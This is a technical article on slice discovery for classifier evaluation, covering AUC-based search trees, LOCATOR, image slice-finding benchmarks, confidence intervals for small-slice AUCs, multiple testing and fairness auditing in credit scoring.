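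Images have no attributes to combine, so researchers cluster their embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent them. Several methods also use the model's errors. Domino (2022) places images and text in a shared embedding space and groups similar images that the model gets wrong in similar ways. It then describes each group with a phrase that lies close to it in that space. Spotlight looks for dense regions of the embedding space where the model's loss is high.

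### Why AUC is awkward to search with

Searches that add up losses need a loss for each case. AUC doesn't provide one, because it is based on whether pairs of cases are in the right order. Researchers have worked around this in several ways.

The easiest method is to search for slices with high loss and hope that they also have a low AUC. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, point out that standard software can do this by computing each case's loss and then fitting an ordinary regression tree that predicts loss from the attributes. But log loss and the Brier score both depend on the base rate, so the search may just find the groups with the highest default rates.

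Loss can also mislead an analyst who wants to know where one model is worse than another. Tafvizi and colleagues compared a logistic regression with a random forest on US census data. The logistic regression had the lower log loss (0.36 against 0.48), and the random forest had the lower Gini impurity (0.19 against 0.24), a measure of error unrelated to the Gini coefficient. Each model scored better on the measure that its training minimises. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89.

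#### Giving each case its share of the AUC

Tafvizi and colleagues instead divide the AUC among individual cases. A positive's credit is the share of negatives that it outranks, and a negative's credit is the share of positives that outrank it. For the five applicants from the start, the credits are:

| Applicant | Score | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulter | 0.8 | 3/3 |
| Repayer | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| Defaulter | 0.4 | 2/3 |
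| Repayer | 0.3 | 2/2 |
| Repayer | 0.1 | 2/2 |

The average credit among the defaulters and the average among the repayers both equal the AUC, 5/6. Since each case has its own credit, a regression tree can search for slices where credit is low. To reduce false discoveries, Tafvizi and colleagues fit the tree on part of the test data and check each slice's average on the rest.

The paper's tree for Lending Club defaults split the loans mainly by interest rate. The paper divides each pair's credit between its two members, so the figures here are doubled to match the AUC scale.

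| Loans | Average credit |
|---|---|
| All | 0.70 |
| Interest rate up to 12.5%, grade A | 0.90 |
| Interest rate up to 12.5%, other grades | 0.76 |
| Interest rate from 12.5% to 15.4% | 0.66 |
| Interest rate above 15.4% | 0.58 |

A model that predicted everyone's true risk exactly would produce the same pattern, so the table doesn't establish that this model works well for grade A loans and badly for expensive ones. Each borrower's credit depends on how they rank against all borrowers, not just those in the slice. Most grade A borrowers repay and have low scores, so nearly every defaulter outranks them and their credit is close to 1. The few who default get almost no credit, but they barely affect the average. Many borrowers with expensive loans have high scores because they are risky, and those who repay get little credit.

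The method does work on the lender that ranks thin-file borrowers at random. Thin-file borrowers have an average credit of 0.62, compared with 0.85 for thick-file borrowers, so a tree would find that slice. The ranking within the slice is worse than it looks from the 0.62.

Credits can also show where a new model improves on an old one. On Lending Club data, the gain from a more complex model was twice as large for loans with interest rates above 21.3% as for loans overall. On the census data, a simple model that used only age and education did better than a larger one for married people under 33 with more than eight years of education.

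Tafvizi and colleagues also fit trees to the pairs themselves. They sample positives and negatives, form every pair, and label each pair 1 if it is in the right order and 0 if it isn't. Each split uses an attribute of either the positive or the negative. A leaf might contain defaulters of one kind paired with repayers of another, and its average label is the cross-group AUC for those two slices. At Lending Club, the model had trouble ordering pairs in which the defaulter had a 36-month loan and a high credit score and the repayer had a low credit score. A search on single cases would not have returned that combination directly. The method needs a sample because even 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives make a million pairs.

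#### Trees that compare AUCs directly

Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson avoid per-case numbers altogether. For every possible split, their method computes the AUC on each side and then

Split score = (AUC on the left − AUC on the right)² / estimated variance of the difference

The tree makes the split with the highest score, then repeats the process on each side. Dividing by the variance lowers the score of large differences estimated from only a few defaults. In the lending example, splitting by file thickness gives AUCs of 0.50 and 0.85, with standard errors of about 0.023 and 0.011, so the score is roughly 190. If the true AUCs were equal, a split chosen in advance would score above 4 only about 5% of the time.

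A tree grown this way is usually too large. The method removes branches whose splits don't score highly enough to justify the extra complexity, and uses cross-validation to choose among the smaller trees that result. The three researchers also recommend estimating the final AUCs on separate data, because estimates from the data used to build the tree are likely to be biased. They warn that a single tree can vary a lot from sample to sample. Averaging many trees makes the estimates steadier but no longer gives an analyst a list of slices.

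Because this search relies on within-group AUCs, it can't detect a group whose scores are all too high. Detecting that problem requires a search based on false positive rates or cross-group pairs.

### LOCATOR: an AUC around each person

Ren and colleagues, whose local AUC weights each pair by how closely both its members resemble one chosen person, built that measure into a search method called LOCATOR in October 2026. They applied it to the PREVENT equations for heart disease, using 17,748 adults from NHANES, a US health survey. Of these, 756 later died of cardiovascular disease. The search has six steps:

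1. Put 70% of the people in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Measure how much each two people in the training set differ across all their recorded characteristics, and turn the differences into weights.
3. Compute the local AUC around each person in the training set.
4. Train XGBoost to predict a person's local AUC from their characteristics.
5. Use it to predict the local AUC for each person in the test set, and divide them at the median.
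6. Compute the ordinary AUC of PREVENT in each half.

The last step, step 6, matters most because it checks the result on people the search hasn't seen, and it uses the usual AUC instead of the local AUC, which is new and slightly unfamiliar.

| Data | AUC, half predicted to be weak | AUC, half predicted to be strong |
|---|---|---|
| Main split of the US survey | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Average of 100 runs with different random seeds | 0.744 | 0.822 |
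| UK Biobank | 0.708 | 0.761 |

The weak half's AUC of 0.78 in the first row may be a mistake. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.77, which excludes 0.78, and its discussion section gives the AUC as 0.73, the midpoint of that interval. The main results also appear to come from the random seed with the largest gap between the halves, so the average gap over 100 seeds, about 0.08, is a better guide to what the method can do.

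Ren and colleagues ran a harder test by applying the XGBoost model from the US data to 355,122 people in UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers. The AUC was 0.761 in the half predicted to be strong and 0.708 in the half predicted to be weak, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The abstract can be misread as reporting the reverse, because it lists the AUCs as 0.76 and 0.71 right after a sentence that mentions the weak half first. The gap shrank to 0.05 but persisted in a different country, even though some of the US variables had to be approximated. For example, the researchers estimated a US measure of income from a British index of deprivation.

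The people in the weak half tended to be older and in poorer health. In one breakdown of the US data, their average age was 56, compared with 46 in the strong half. A third of the weak half smoked, compared with a tenth of the strong half, and 39% took medicine for high blood pressure, compared with 9%. The abstract puts education first among the most important characteristics, but the results section puts age first and leaves education out of the top five.

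Ren and colleagues overstate their case when they say LOCATOR finds weak regions "without loss of power" because it never discards anyone. With their weights, a pair of people who each differ from the chosen person by 0.3 gets about 1/1,900 of the weight of a pair who each differ by 0.1. For someone with an unusual combination of characteristics, most of the weight may therefore fall on very few deaths.

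The XGBoost model predicted local AUCs in the test set with an R² of 0.97. But similar people have similar local AUCs by construction, so a flexible model should be able to predict them from the same characteristics even if the differences between regions are due to chance.

One simulation by Ren and colleagues is somewhat reassuring on that point. When the search had only random noise to divide people by, the ROC curves of the two halves had overlapping confidence bands. In another simulation, the model under test was the one that had generated the data, yet the search still split the data into halves with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.88. The weak half lay in the middle of the score range, where positives and negatives overlap. The strong half combined the two ends of the range, so many of its pairs matched a positive with a very high score and a negative with a very low one. Pooling groups with different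 base rates produces a high AUC for the same reason. A weak region is therefore worth investigating, but it is not by itself evidence of a faulty model.

### Images and text

Recent work on images and text tests slice discovery more systematically, using datasets whose weak slices are already known. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds are shown against water, and models tend to fail on those shown against land. A good search method should find that group without being given it in advance.

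*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that first predicts concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the answer from those concepts. The method finds the concepts that most influence wrong answers, clusters the misclassified images by the network's predictions for those concepts, and describes each cluster by its defining concepts. The paper compares it with earlier methods by matching each known slice to the closest discovered one and counting how many of the ten most typical images in the discovered slice belong to the known one. The table shows the average share for networks that learned both stages together.

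| Dataset | k-means | Spotlight | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

k-means, which clusters by similarity and ignores errors, did badly everywhere. This is a warning for anyone who clusters borrowers and hopes that the model's failures will line up with the clusters.

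CB-SLICE had some advantages in this comparison. It receives only the misclassified images, while the other methods have to separate failures from successes. Its concepts also include the backgrounds and colours that cause the failures, so in a sense somebody has already named the slices. But a slice made up only of errors doesn't show how often the model fails on that kind of image. For example, the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, and a cluster of failures leaves those images out. To measure the error rate or compute an AUC, an analyst has to collect every case that fits the slice's description, including those the model got right.

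In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from a language model's guesses about why an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", instead of from clusters. A second model scores how well each image region fits a guess, and the method keeps the guesses for which errors become more common as the fit improves. The researchers tested it on 42 slices that three experts had defined after studying real errors. On the object detection slices, 73% of the top ten examples were correct, compared with 63% for the best alternative. However, to build this benchmark, they replaced all predictions outside the 42 slices with the right answers. A real model also makes many scattered mistakes, and the search would have to distinguish the slices from these.

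Other methods rely on a person's help. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on comments from a toxicity dataset in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. An annotator says whether a few comments belong to a slice, a simple classifier learns from the answers, and the annotator then labels the comments on which the classifier is least certain. A few hundred answers were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians accurately. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as comments that people disagreed with, were harder to recognise because they share no obvious vocabulary. One classifier reached an accuracy of 85.8% on that slice with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. A bank could use this approach to find the rest of a new type of fraud with far fewer labels, but only after its investigators had noticed some cases.

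Engineers have also begun to use slices to test systems built on language models. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses them to help decide which tests to rerun after a change to a system that repairs software.

### Can people rely on the slices?

A discovered slice is useful only if its members have something in common, and how much they appear to share depends on how many of them one looks at. In the comparison by Konforti and colleagues, 62% of Domino's ten most typical images for the Waterbirds slices were right, but only 24% of all the images in those slices were right. On MNIST-Sum, the figures were 41% and 2%. An analyst who looked only at the top ten could see a clear pattern and wrongly assume that it held for the whole slice. The drop was smaller for CB-SLICE, from 83% to 76% on Waterbirds and from 100% to 95% on MNIST-Sum.

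Written descriptions can mislead in the same way. For one slice of misclassified pictures of women, Domino's explanation included the word "man", and another method produced "native". Konforti and colleagues point out that such phrases come from a separate language model, which has its own biases and no access to the reasons for the error.

Slice-finding methods vary in how repeatable their results are. Over five runs on Waterbirds, the share of right images in Domino's slices averaged 0.24, with a large standard deviation of 0.17. LOCATOR divides people into two halves, and the half it labeled weak had the lower AUC on average across 100 runs and again in a second country. That is stronger evidence than most methods have, but half a population is easier to find consistently than a slice of 3%.

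Most of these tests measure whether a method can recover a slice that researchers already knew about, not whether an analyst would understand an unfamiliar slice or do anything useful with it. Cabrera and colleagues demonstrated FairVis by using it themselves on income and reoffending data, which shows that experts who know the tool well can find things with it.

A search can also find only failures that appear in the test data. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, replaced the backgrounds in pictures of water birds on water, which a model had classified with 92.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 93.2% with a different water background but 40.6% with a land background. The group's original accuracy did not reveal this problem. Similarly, if a lender is about to enter a new region and its test set has no borrowers from there, no slicing method can find the model's failures on those borrowers.

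### Comparing the methods on credit and fraud data

Credit and fraud data have no benchmark like Waterbirds, where the weak slices are known and methods can be scored on whether they find them. The published results each cover one method, either trees fitted to Lending Club loans or clustering of card payments and Taiwanese credit card clients. They use different data and different measures of weakness, so they can't show which method is best.

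A small example shows how much the answer can depend on the choice. Suppose the earlier model, which scored three groups of 100 people with default rates of 2%, 10% and 60%, predicts exactly the group's default rate for each person.

| Group's default rate | Average log loss | Average credit | Within-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

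The model can't rank people within any of the groups, but a search on either loss or credits would report the riskiest group as the weak slice.

A tree that compares AUCs would fail in a different way. It would first separate the safest group, with an AUC of 0.5, from the other two, whose combined AUC is 0.775. It would not then divide those two, because the split score depends on the difference in AUC and both sides would have an AUC of 0.5. The tree would report one weak slice and one reasonably good one, even though the model ranks no better than chance within either group in the good slice. A discovered slice's AUC is also pooled, so it can hide failures just as the overall AUC does.

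A lender's records already contain named attributes, so combining them is a sensible place to start, and the resulting slices are easier to explain than clusters. The metric to search on depends on the suspected fault. The lender can use a tree that compares AUCs to look for poor ranking, or search on false positive rates to look for groups whose scores are too high. It can then compute the AUC, default rate and false positive rate of any slice it finds on data not used in the search, and divide the slice again by the attributes that best predict default.

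## How much data does a slice need?

A slice's AUC may be low because the model is weak there or because of which cases happened to end up in the test data. The slice's total size is a poor guide to which explanation is right. The precision of the AUC depends mostly on the number of cases with the rarer outcome, which in lending and fraud is nearly always the positive one. The AUC for a slice of 5,000 card payments with 10 frauds is about three times as uncertain as the AUC for a slice of 300 borrowers with 100 defaults.

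### Why the rarer class sets the precision

An AUC averages over pairs, so a slice can seem to have far more data than it does. In Hanley and McNeil's example of 109 CT scans, the AUC of 0.893 came from 2,958 pairs. If those pairs were independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be about 0.006. Hanley and McNeil calculated 0.032, which is larger because each scan appears in more than 50 pairs, so one oddly rated scan affects all of them.

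For an AUC of A, with P positives and N negatives, their formula is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. An analyst can estimate both from the data. Someone who has only the AUC, A, can assume a typical shape for the ROC curve, which gives Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

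Unless the slice is tiny, the formula is very close to a sum of two parts:

SE² ≈ (Q₂ − A²) / P + (Q₁ − A²) / N

Extra positives shrink only the first part, and extra negatives shrink only the second. When positives are scarce, the first part makes up nearly the whole sum. The table shows the result for an AUC of 0.85 and a base rate of 5%. The 95% interval is the AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

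| Positives | Cases in the slice | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.077 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| 25 | 500 | 0.049 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 400 | 8,000 | 0.012 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| 1,600 | 32,000 | 0.006 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many positives. A lender needs about 50 defaults in a slice, or 2,500 borrowers at a default rate of 2%, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the slice's true AUC is 0.75 rather than 0.85. Detecting a fall to 0.80 with the same probability takes about 200 defaults, or 10,000 borrowers.

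### A thin-file slice with 37 positives

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) tested models on household surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The surveys don't record defaults, so a positive is someone who owns a bank account, and the results are about access to banking rather than loan repayment.

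The main model is a hybrid of a logistic regression and boosted decision trees. The trees are trained to predict the regression's errors, and their correction gets more weight where the regression's predictions are less certain. The researchers trained the models on 60% of the respondents, tuned them on 20% and tested them on the other 20%.

The surveys contain no credit files, so "thin file" means a low score on an index of education, phone access and formal employment. The cut-off was meant to select the bottom quarter, but 1,559 of the 4,705 people in the test set fell below it, presumably because many had tied scores. Only about 37 of those 1,559 people (2.4%) owned a bank account.

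| Model | AUC, everyone | AUC, thin file | 95% interval, thin file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.854 | 0.782 | 0.700 to 0.852 |
| Hybrid | 0.869 | 0.840 | 0.770 to 0.911 |
| XGBoost | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.785 to 0.923 |

Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the hybrid's thin-file AUC a standard error of about 0.041 and an interval from 0.76 to 0.92, slightly wider than the published interval, which the researchers got by resampling. Both intervals easily include 0.869, so the data can't show whether the hybrid ranks thin-file people worse than everyone. About 99% of the variance comes from having only 37 account holders. Doubling their number would reduce the standard error to 0.029, while quadrupling the number of people without accounts would leave it at 0.041.

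Even a precise figure of 0.840 would be hard to compare with 0.869, because 0.869 is a pooled AUC. Only 2% of the pairs used to compute it consist of two thin-file people. Another 36% consist of an account holder from outside the slice and a thin-file person who has no account. These pairs are probably easy to rank, since about 20% of people outside the slice have accounts. The AUC among everyone outside the slice would be a better comparison.

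### Intervals from DeLong's method and the bootstrap

DeLong's method needs the individual scores but makes no assumption about the shape of the ROC curve. It starts from the credits that Tafvizi and colleagues used to search for slices, which give the share of each case's pairs that are in the right order. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the positives' credits and divide it by the number of positives.
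2. Do the same for the negatives.
3. Add the two results and take the square root.

Of the five applicants in the opening example, the two defaulters have credits of 1 and 2/3. Their variance is 1/18, and dividing by 2 gives 1/36. The three repayers have credits of 1/2, 1 and 1. Their variance is 1/12, and dividing by 3 also gives 1/36. The standard error is √(1/36 + 1/36), or about 0.24, so the AUC of 0.83 provides almost no evidence about the model.

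*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares this method with Hanley and McNeil's shortcut on 40 sets of results from a drug-screening program. The two methods agreed very closely. They differed most on the two sets with the fewest positives, which had 8 and 16.

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling. The computer draws a new sample from the slice, with replacement, so some people appear twice and others not at all. It computes the AUC, repeats both steps perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. It is best to draw the positives and negatives separately, as *pROC*, a software package for ROC curves, does by default. Otherwise, in a slice with three positives, about 5% of the samples would contain no positives and have no AUC.

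None of these methods works well for very small slices. If all five positives in a slice outrank every negative, all three give an interval from 1 to 1, as if there were no uncertainty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tested bootstrap intervals for F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when 10% of cases were positive. With 30 to 100 cases, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time rarely reached even 90%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) links most failures of classifier intervals to imbalanced classes.

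Repeated records are another problem, because 20 fraudulent payments on one stolen card are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that Hanley and McNeil's formula can understate uncertainty when patients contribute several lesions each. A bank can account for repeated records by resampling whole customers instead of payments.

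### Two models tested on the same people

The hybrid's AUC is 0.058 higher than logistic regression's among thin-file people, but only 0.015 higher among everyone. Kanziga and colleagues take this as evidence that the correction helps most where files are thin. However, the two models' intervals for thin-file people overlap heavily, and the paper reports tests of the difference only for the full population.

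Overlapping intervals don't settle the matter, because both models ranked the same people. If the 37 account holders happened to be easy to identify, both AUCs would be too high, and much of that error would cancel in the difference. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the formula:

Variance of the difference = variance of AUC 1 + variance of AUC 2 − 2 × covariance

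The covariance measures how much the two AUCs vary together from sample to sample. In the full test set, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.009. If each model had been tested on a different set of people, the interval for the 0.015 gain would have been about −0.011 to 0.041. Kanziga and colleagues report a paired interval of 0.011 to 0.020.

To make a paired comparison with DeLong's method, an analyst subtracts each person's credit under one model from their credit under the other, then applies the three steps to the differences. With the bootstrap, the analyst computes both AUCs on each new sample and records the gap.

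The published intervals imply that the gain in the thin-file slice would be statistically significant if the two AUCs were correlated above about 0.7. A correlation that high is plausible, since one model is built on the other and the correlation in the full test set seems to be about 0.97. But the hybrid's advantage among thin-file people is unproven until someone runs the paired test.

### How many healthy slices look weak?

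A lender that tests 100 slices at the 5% level should expect to flag about five even if the model works equally well in all of them. Roughly half of those will look unusually weak and half unusually strong. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 99.4%. If each slice has 25 defaults and a true AUC of 0.85, the worst of the 100 will typically have a measured AUC of about 0.73, which the lender could easily mistake for a real subgroup failure.

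The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 slices, each interval becomes about 1.8 times as wide, and a lender needs about three times as many positives to get the original precision back.

Another approach limits the share of flags that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the expected share of false flags below 10%, it compares the smallest of 100 p-values with 0.1%, the next with 0.2%, and so on. It finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that slice and every slice before it.

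Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, applied this to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants. They searched all combinations of race, sex and age (the paper gives the number of groups as both 48 and 58) for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, which an audit by race alone would have missed. Overlapping flags can be one finding counted several times. For example, a similar test for low precision flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

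An auditor who wants to certify that no group does badly needs bounds that hold for every group at once. Cherian and Candès get them from the bootstrap. In each resample, they measure how far every group's result moves from its original value and keep the largest movement. The spread of those largest movements sets the margin for all the groups. The method scales the movements by group size, because small groups' results vary more and would otherwise dominate. When groups overlap, it is less conservative than Bonferroni's correction because their results tend to move together.

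The guarantee holds only for large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold for every group 90% of the time did so in 84% of trials with 100 cases and 88% with 1,600. The theory covers metrics that average a value for each case, such as a false positive rate or a Brier score, but not AUC, which averages over pairs of cases. A bank could bootstrap the largest movement in AUC in the same way, but Cherian and Candès don't prove that this works.

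Slices found by search need more care, because a search through thousands of candidates may have picked one that scored poorly by chance. Like Tafvizi and colleagues, Cherian and Candès suggest testing these slices on data that the search hasn't used. The lender then has to correct only for the number of slices tested on that data. However, splitting the data leaves fewer positives for the test. If Kanziga and colleagues had found their slice by searching half the test set, they would have had about 18 account holders left to confirm it, and a standard error of about 0.06.

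### Could the audit have detected a gap?

When a test finds no significant gap, the model may treat groups equally, or the groups may be too small for the test to detect a gap. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, examine this problem with simulated patients, for whom they know the truth. They created 16 disease-prediction tasks with 12,000 patients each and compared groups defined by 15 attributes. They measured the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate.

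The true positive rate depends only on positives, so Roy and colleagues treat the number of positives in the smallest group as the effective sample size. From this number, n, they calculate the smallest gap that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting:

Smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n)

The 0.3 is an assumed rate, and 2.8 combines the 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection.

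| Attribute | Largest gap | Positives in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.509 | 39 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance | 0.703 | 3 | 1.02 | Not tested |
| Income and race | 0.641 | Fewer than 1 | 2.98 | Not tested |

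The age gap was never significant, but an audit with so few positives would probably have missed a gap twice as large. For 12 of the 15 attributes, the observed gap was smaller than the smallest gap the audit could detect. Roy and colleagues recommend printing both figures side by side, which would take an auditor very little extra work.

The detectable gaps are rough estimates, however. The disability gap of 0.095 was significant in all 16 tasks, even though it was well below the estimated limit of 0.17. The limits seem to describe one simulated set of patients, while the tests combined three. Tripling the positives would lower the limit to about 0.10 for disability and about 0.19 for age, which is still well above the observed age gap.

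Slices that combine several attributes quickly become small. The lender in the earlier example has 650 defaults among 10,000 borrowers. Splitting the borrowers by five races, two sexes and four age bands leaves an average of 16 defaults per group, and many groups would have far fewer. In the simulated data, the smallest detectable gap for race and insurance together is 1.02, but two rates can't differ by more than 1.

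With more groups, the largest gap also tends to be bigger by chance. Race and insurance together make 14 groups, or 91 pairs, and the largest of 91 noisy differences will be big even if the model performs equally well for every group. The gaps for combinations are the largest in the table, but Roy and colleagues rightly don't claim them as findings.

### When the measurement itself creates the gap

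Some metrics also make a model look worse on small groups than it is. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 10 borrowers a 10% chance of default. Their observed default rate will still differ from 10% by an average of 7 percentage points. With 1,000 such borrowers, the average difference is less than 1 point. A calibration measure that adds up these differences will therefore tend to show worse calibration for a small group than for a large one, even when the model is perfectly calibrated for both.

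A programming choice can distort results more. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) audited a detector of fake faces and at first found significant differences in calibration by gender, age and skin appearance. The measure sorted images by predicted probability, divided them into 15 equal bins, and compared the average prediction with the share of fakes in each bin. Many of the recalibrated scores were tied, and the software left tied images in their original order, which listed real and fake images separately. Some bins therefore contained only real images and others only fakes, so the predictions looked badly wrong in both.

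In one case, the detector gave nearly every image the same probability of being fake, 0.838, and 83% of the images were fake, so the error should have been 0.008. The software reported 0.268. After Biswas broke the ties at random, the subgroup errors fell by a factor of two to four, and every interval for a gap between subgroups included zero.

This doesn't show that the detector is equally well calibrated for everyone. The test images came from only 70 people, so Biswas resampled people rather than individual images, and the interval for the age gap ran from −0.018 to 0.062. The error didn't affect AUC because AUC uses no bins and counts ties as half. Lenders who group borrowers into rating grades also have many tied scores, and they can check their software by giving it the same prediction for every borrower.

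### Borrowing strength from related slices

When a slice is too small to judge alone, an analyst can combine its result with those of similar slices. The usual method, shrinkage, takes a weighted average:

Adjusted AUC = w × (slice's AUC) + (1 − w) × (average AUC of related slices)

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true AUCs across slices, which the analyst estimates from how much the observed AUCs vary beyond what chance would produce. Suppose the average AUC is 0.85, τ is 0.05, and two slices with 5% base rates each have an observed AUC of 0.70. The adjusted AUC is about 0.79 if the slice has 25 positives and about 0.71 if it has 400. Shrinkage also reduces the multiple-testing problem, because the most extreme results usually come from the smallest slices, and those are pulled furthest toward the average.

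For a combination such as "thin file, under 25 and self-employed", a regression can use data from the larger slices that share one or two of those attributes. It estimates an effect for each attribute and lets the combination differ from the sum of those effects only as far as the data support. This will understate a failure that exists only in the combination, like the one Cabrera and colleagues describe.

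All of these methods can hide a real failure in a small slice, much as a pooled AUC does, so an analyst should also report the unadjusted figure and its interval. Combining several quarters of data avoids this trade-off, as long as the model and the borrowers haven't changed much.

### When nobody recorded the group

US lenders generally can't ask applicants their race, except for mortgages, so analysts often infer it. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname, then updates them with figures on where each group lives:

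P(race, given surname and area) ∝ P(race, given surname) × P(area, given race)

Suppose there are only two groups. Of the people with the applicant's surname, 40% are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying each group's share by its relative likelihood gives a ratio of 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, so the applicant has a 67% chance of being Black. The method assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

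Random errors in group labels shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy Black applicants and 10% of creditworthy white ones. If 30% of those labelled Black are really white and 10% of those labelled white are really Black, the measured rates are 17% and 11%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

But the errors are rarely random, and they can also exaggerate a gap. BISG's labels are most certain for Black applicants who live in segregated neighbourhoods. If the lender wrongly refuses 25% of these applicants and 15% of an equal number of Black applicants elsewhere, the true rate for Black applicants is 20%. If the rate for the comparison group is 10%, the true gap is 10 points, but an analyst who keeps only high-confidence labels may see mostly the first group and report a gap of nearly 15.

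Wrong group labels also distort a within-group AUC by turning cross-group pairs into apparent within-group ones. The earlier lender might have to infer who belongs to the thin-file group, and 300 of the 1,000 people it labels as members might really have thick files. With the same score distributions and default rates as before, the group's AUC would then appear to be 0.63, even though the score ranks the true members no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50).

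Analysts can avoid a hard cut-off by counting each person fractionally. Someone with a 67% chance of being Black, for example, counts as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one. This uses everyone's data, but it can still hide a gap among people who share a surname and neighbourhood. If everyone has a 50% chance of belonging to either group, the two measured rates are identical whatever the true gap.

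Albanesi and Vamossy use mortgage records, in which borrowers state their own race, as a partial check, but these records cover only people with mortgages.

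## Why does a model do badly in a slice, and what repairs it?

Once a lender has enough data to rule out chance, a low AUC within a slice has five common causes, and a repair that works for one can be useless for another. The borrowers in the slice may have similar true risks. The recorded features may carry less information about these borrowers, or the training data may include too few of them. Default may depend on different factors in the slice than elsewhere, or the recorded outcomes may be wrong.

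### Members with similar risks

Suppose two slices each contain 2,000 borrowers, of whom 5% default. In slice A, half the borrowers have a 4% chance of default and half have a 6% chance. In slice B, the chances are 1% and 9%. A perfect model predicts each borrower's chance of default exactly.

| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters at lower and higher risk | 40 and 60 | 10 and 90 |
| Repayers at lower and higher risk | 960 and 940 | 990 and 910 |
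| Pairs in the right order | 57,600 | 89,100 |
| Tied pairs | 94,800 | 91,800 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 37,600 | 9,100 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The model is equally good in both slices, but its AUC is much lower in slice A because risk varies less there. Medical statisticians call the mix of risks in a population its case mix.

To check for this, an analyst can work out the AUC that the model would have if its predicted probabilities were right:

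Expected AUC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) × mark(i, j) / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

The sums run over all ordered pairs of people in the slice. The weight pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) is the chance that person i defaults and person j repays, and the mark is 1, ½ or 0 as before. The formula doesn't use the observed outcomes. If the observed AUC matches the expected one and the probabilities are well calibrated, the low AUC comes from a narrow range of predicted risks. If the observed AUC is much lower, the predictions are wrong.

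van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, used this kind of measure on a model that predicts death after a brain injury. The expected AUC was 0.85 in the European hospitals where they developed the model and 0.83 in 36 hospitals elsewhere, so case mix accounts for a drop of 0.02. When they adjusted the predictions to fit the outcomes in those 36 hospitals, the expected AUC fell to 0.78. The other 0.05 therefore comes from faults in the original predictions.

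The lender that ranks thin-file borrowers at random would fail this check. If it converted its scores to probabilities using the relation that holds for thick files, the expected AUC among thin-file borrowers would be about 0.69, but the observed AUC is 0.50. The differences in risk that the model predicts within the group aren't real. This doesn't prove a better model could rank these borrowers, because if each had a 20% chance of default, even a perfect model would have an AUC of 0.50.

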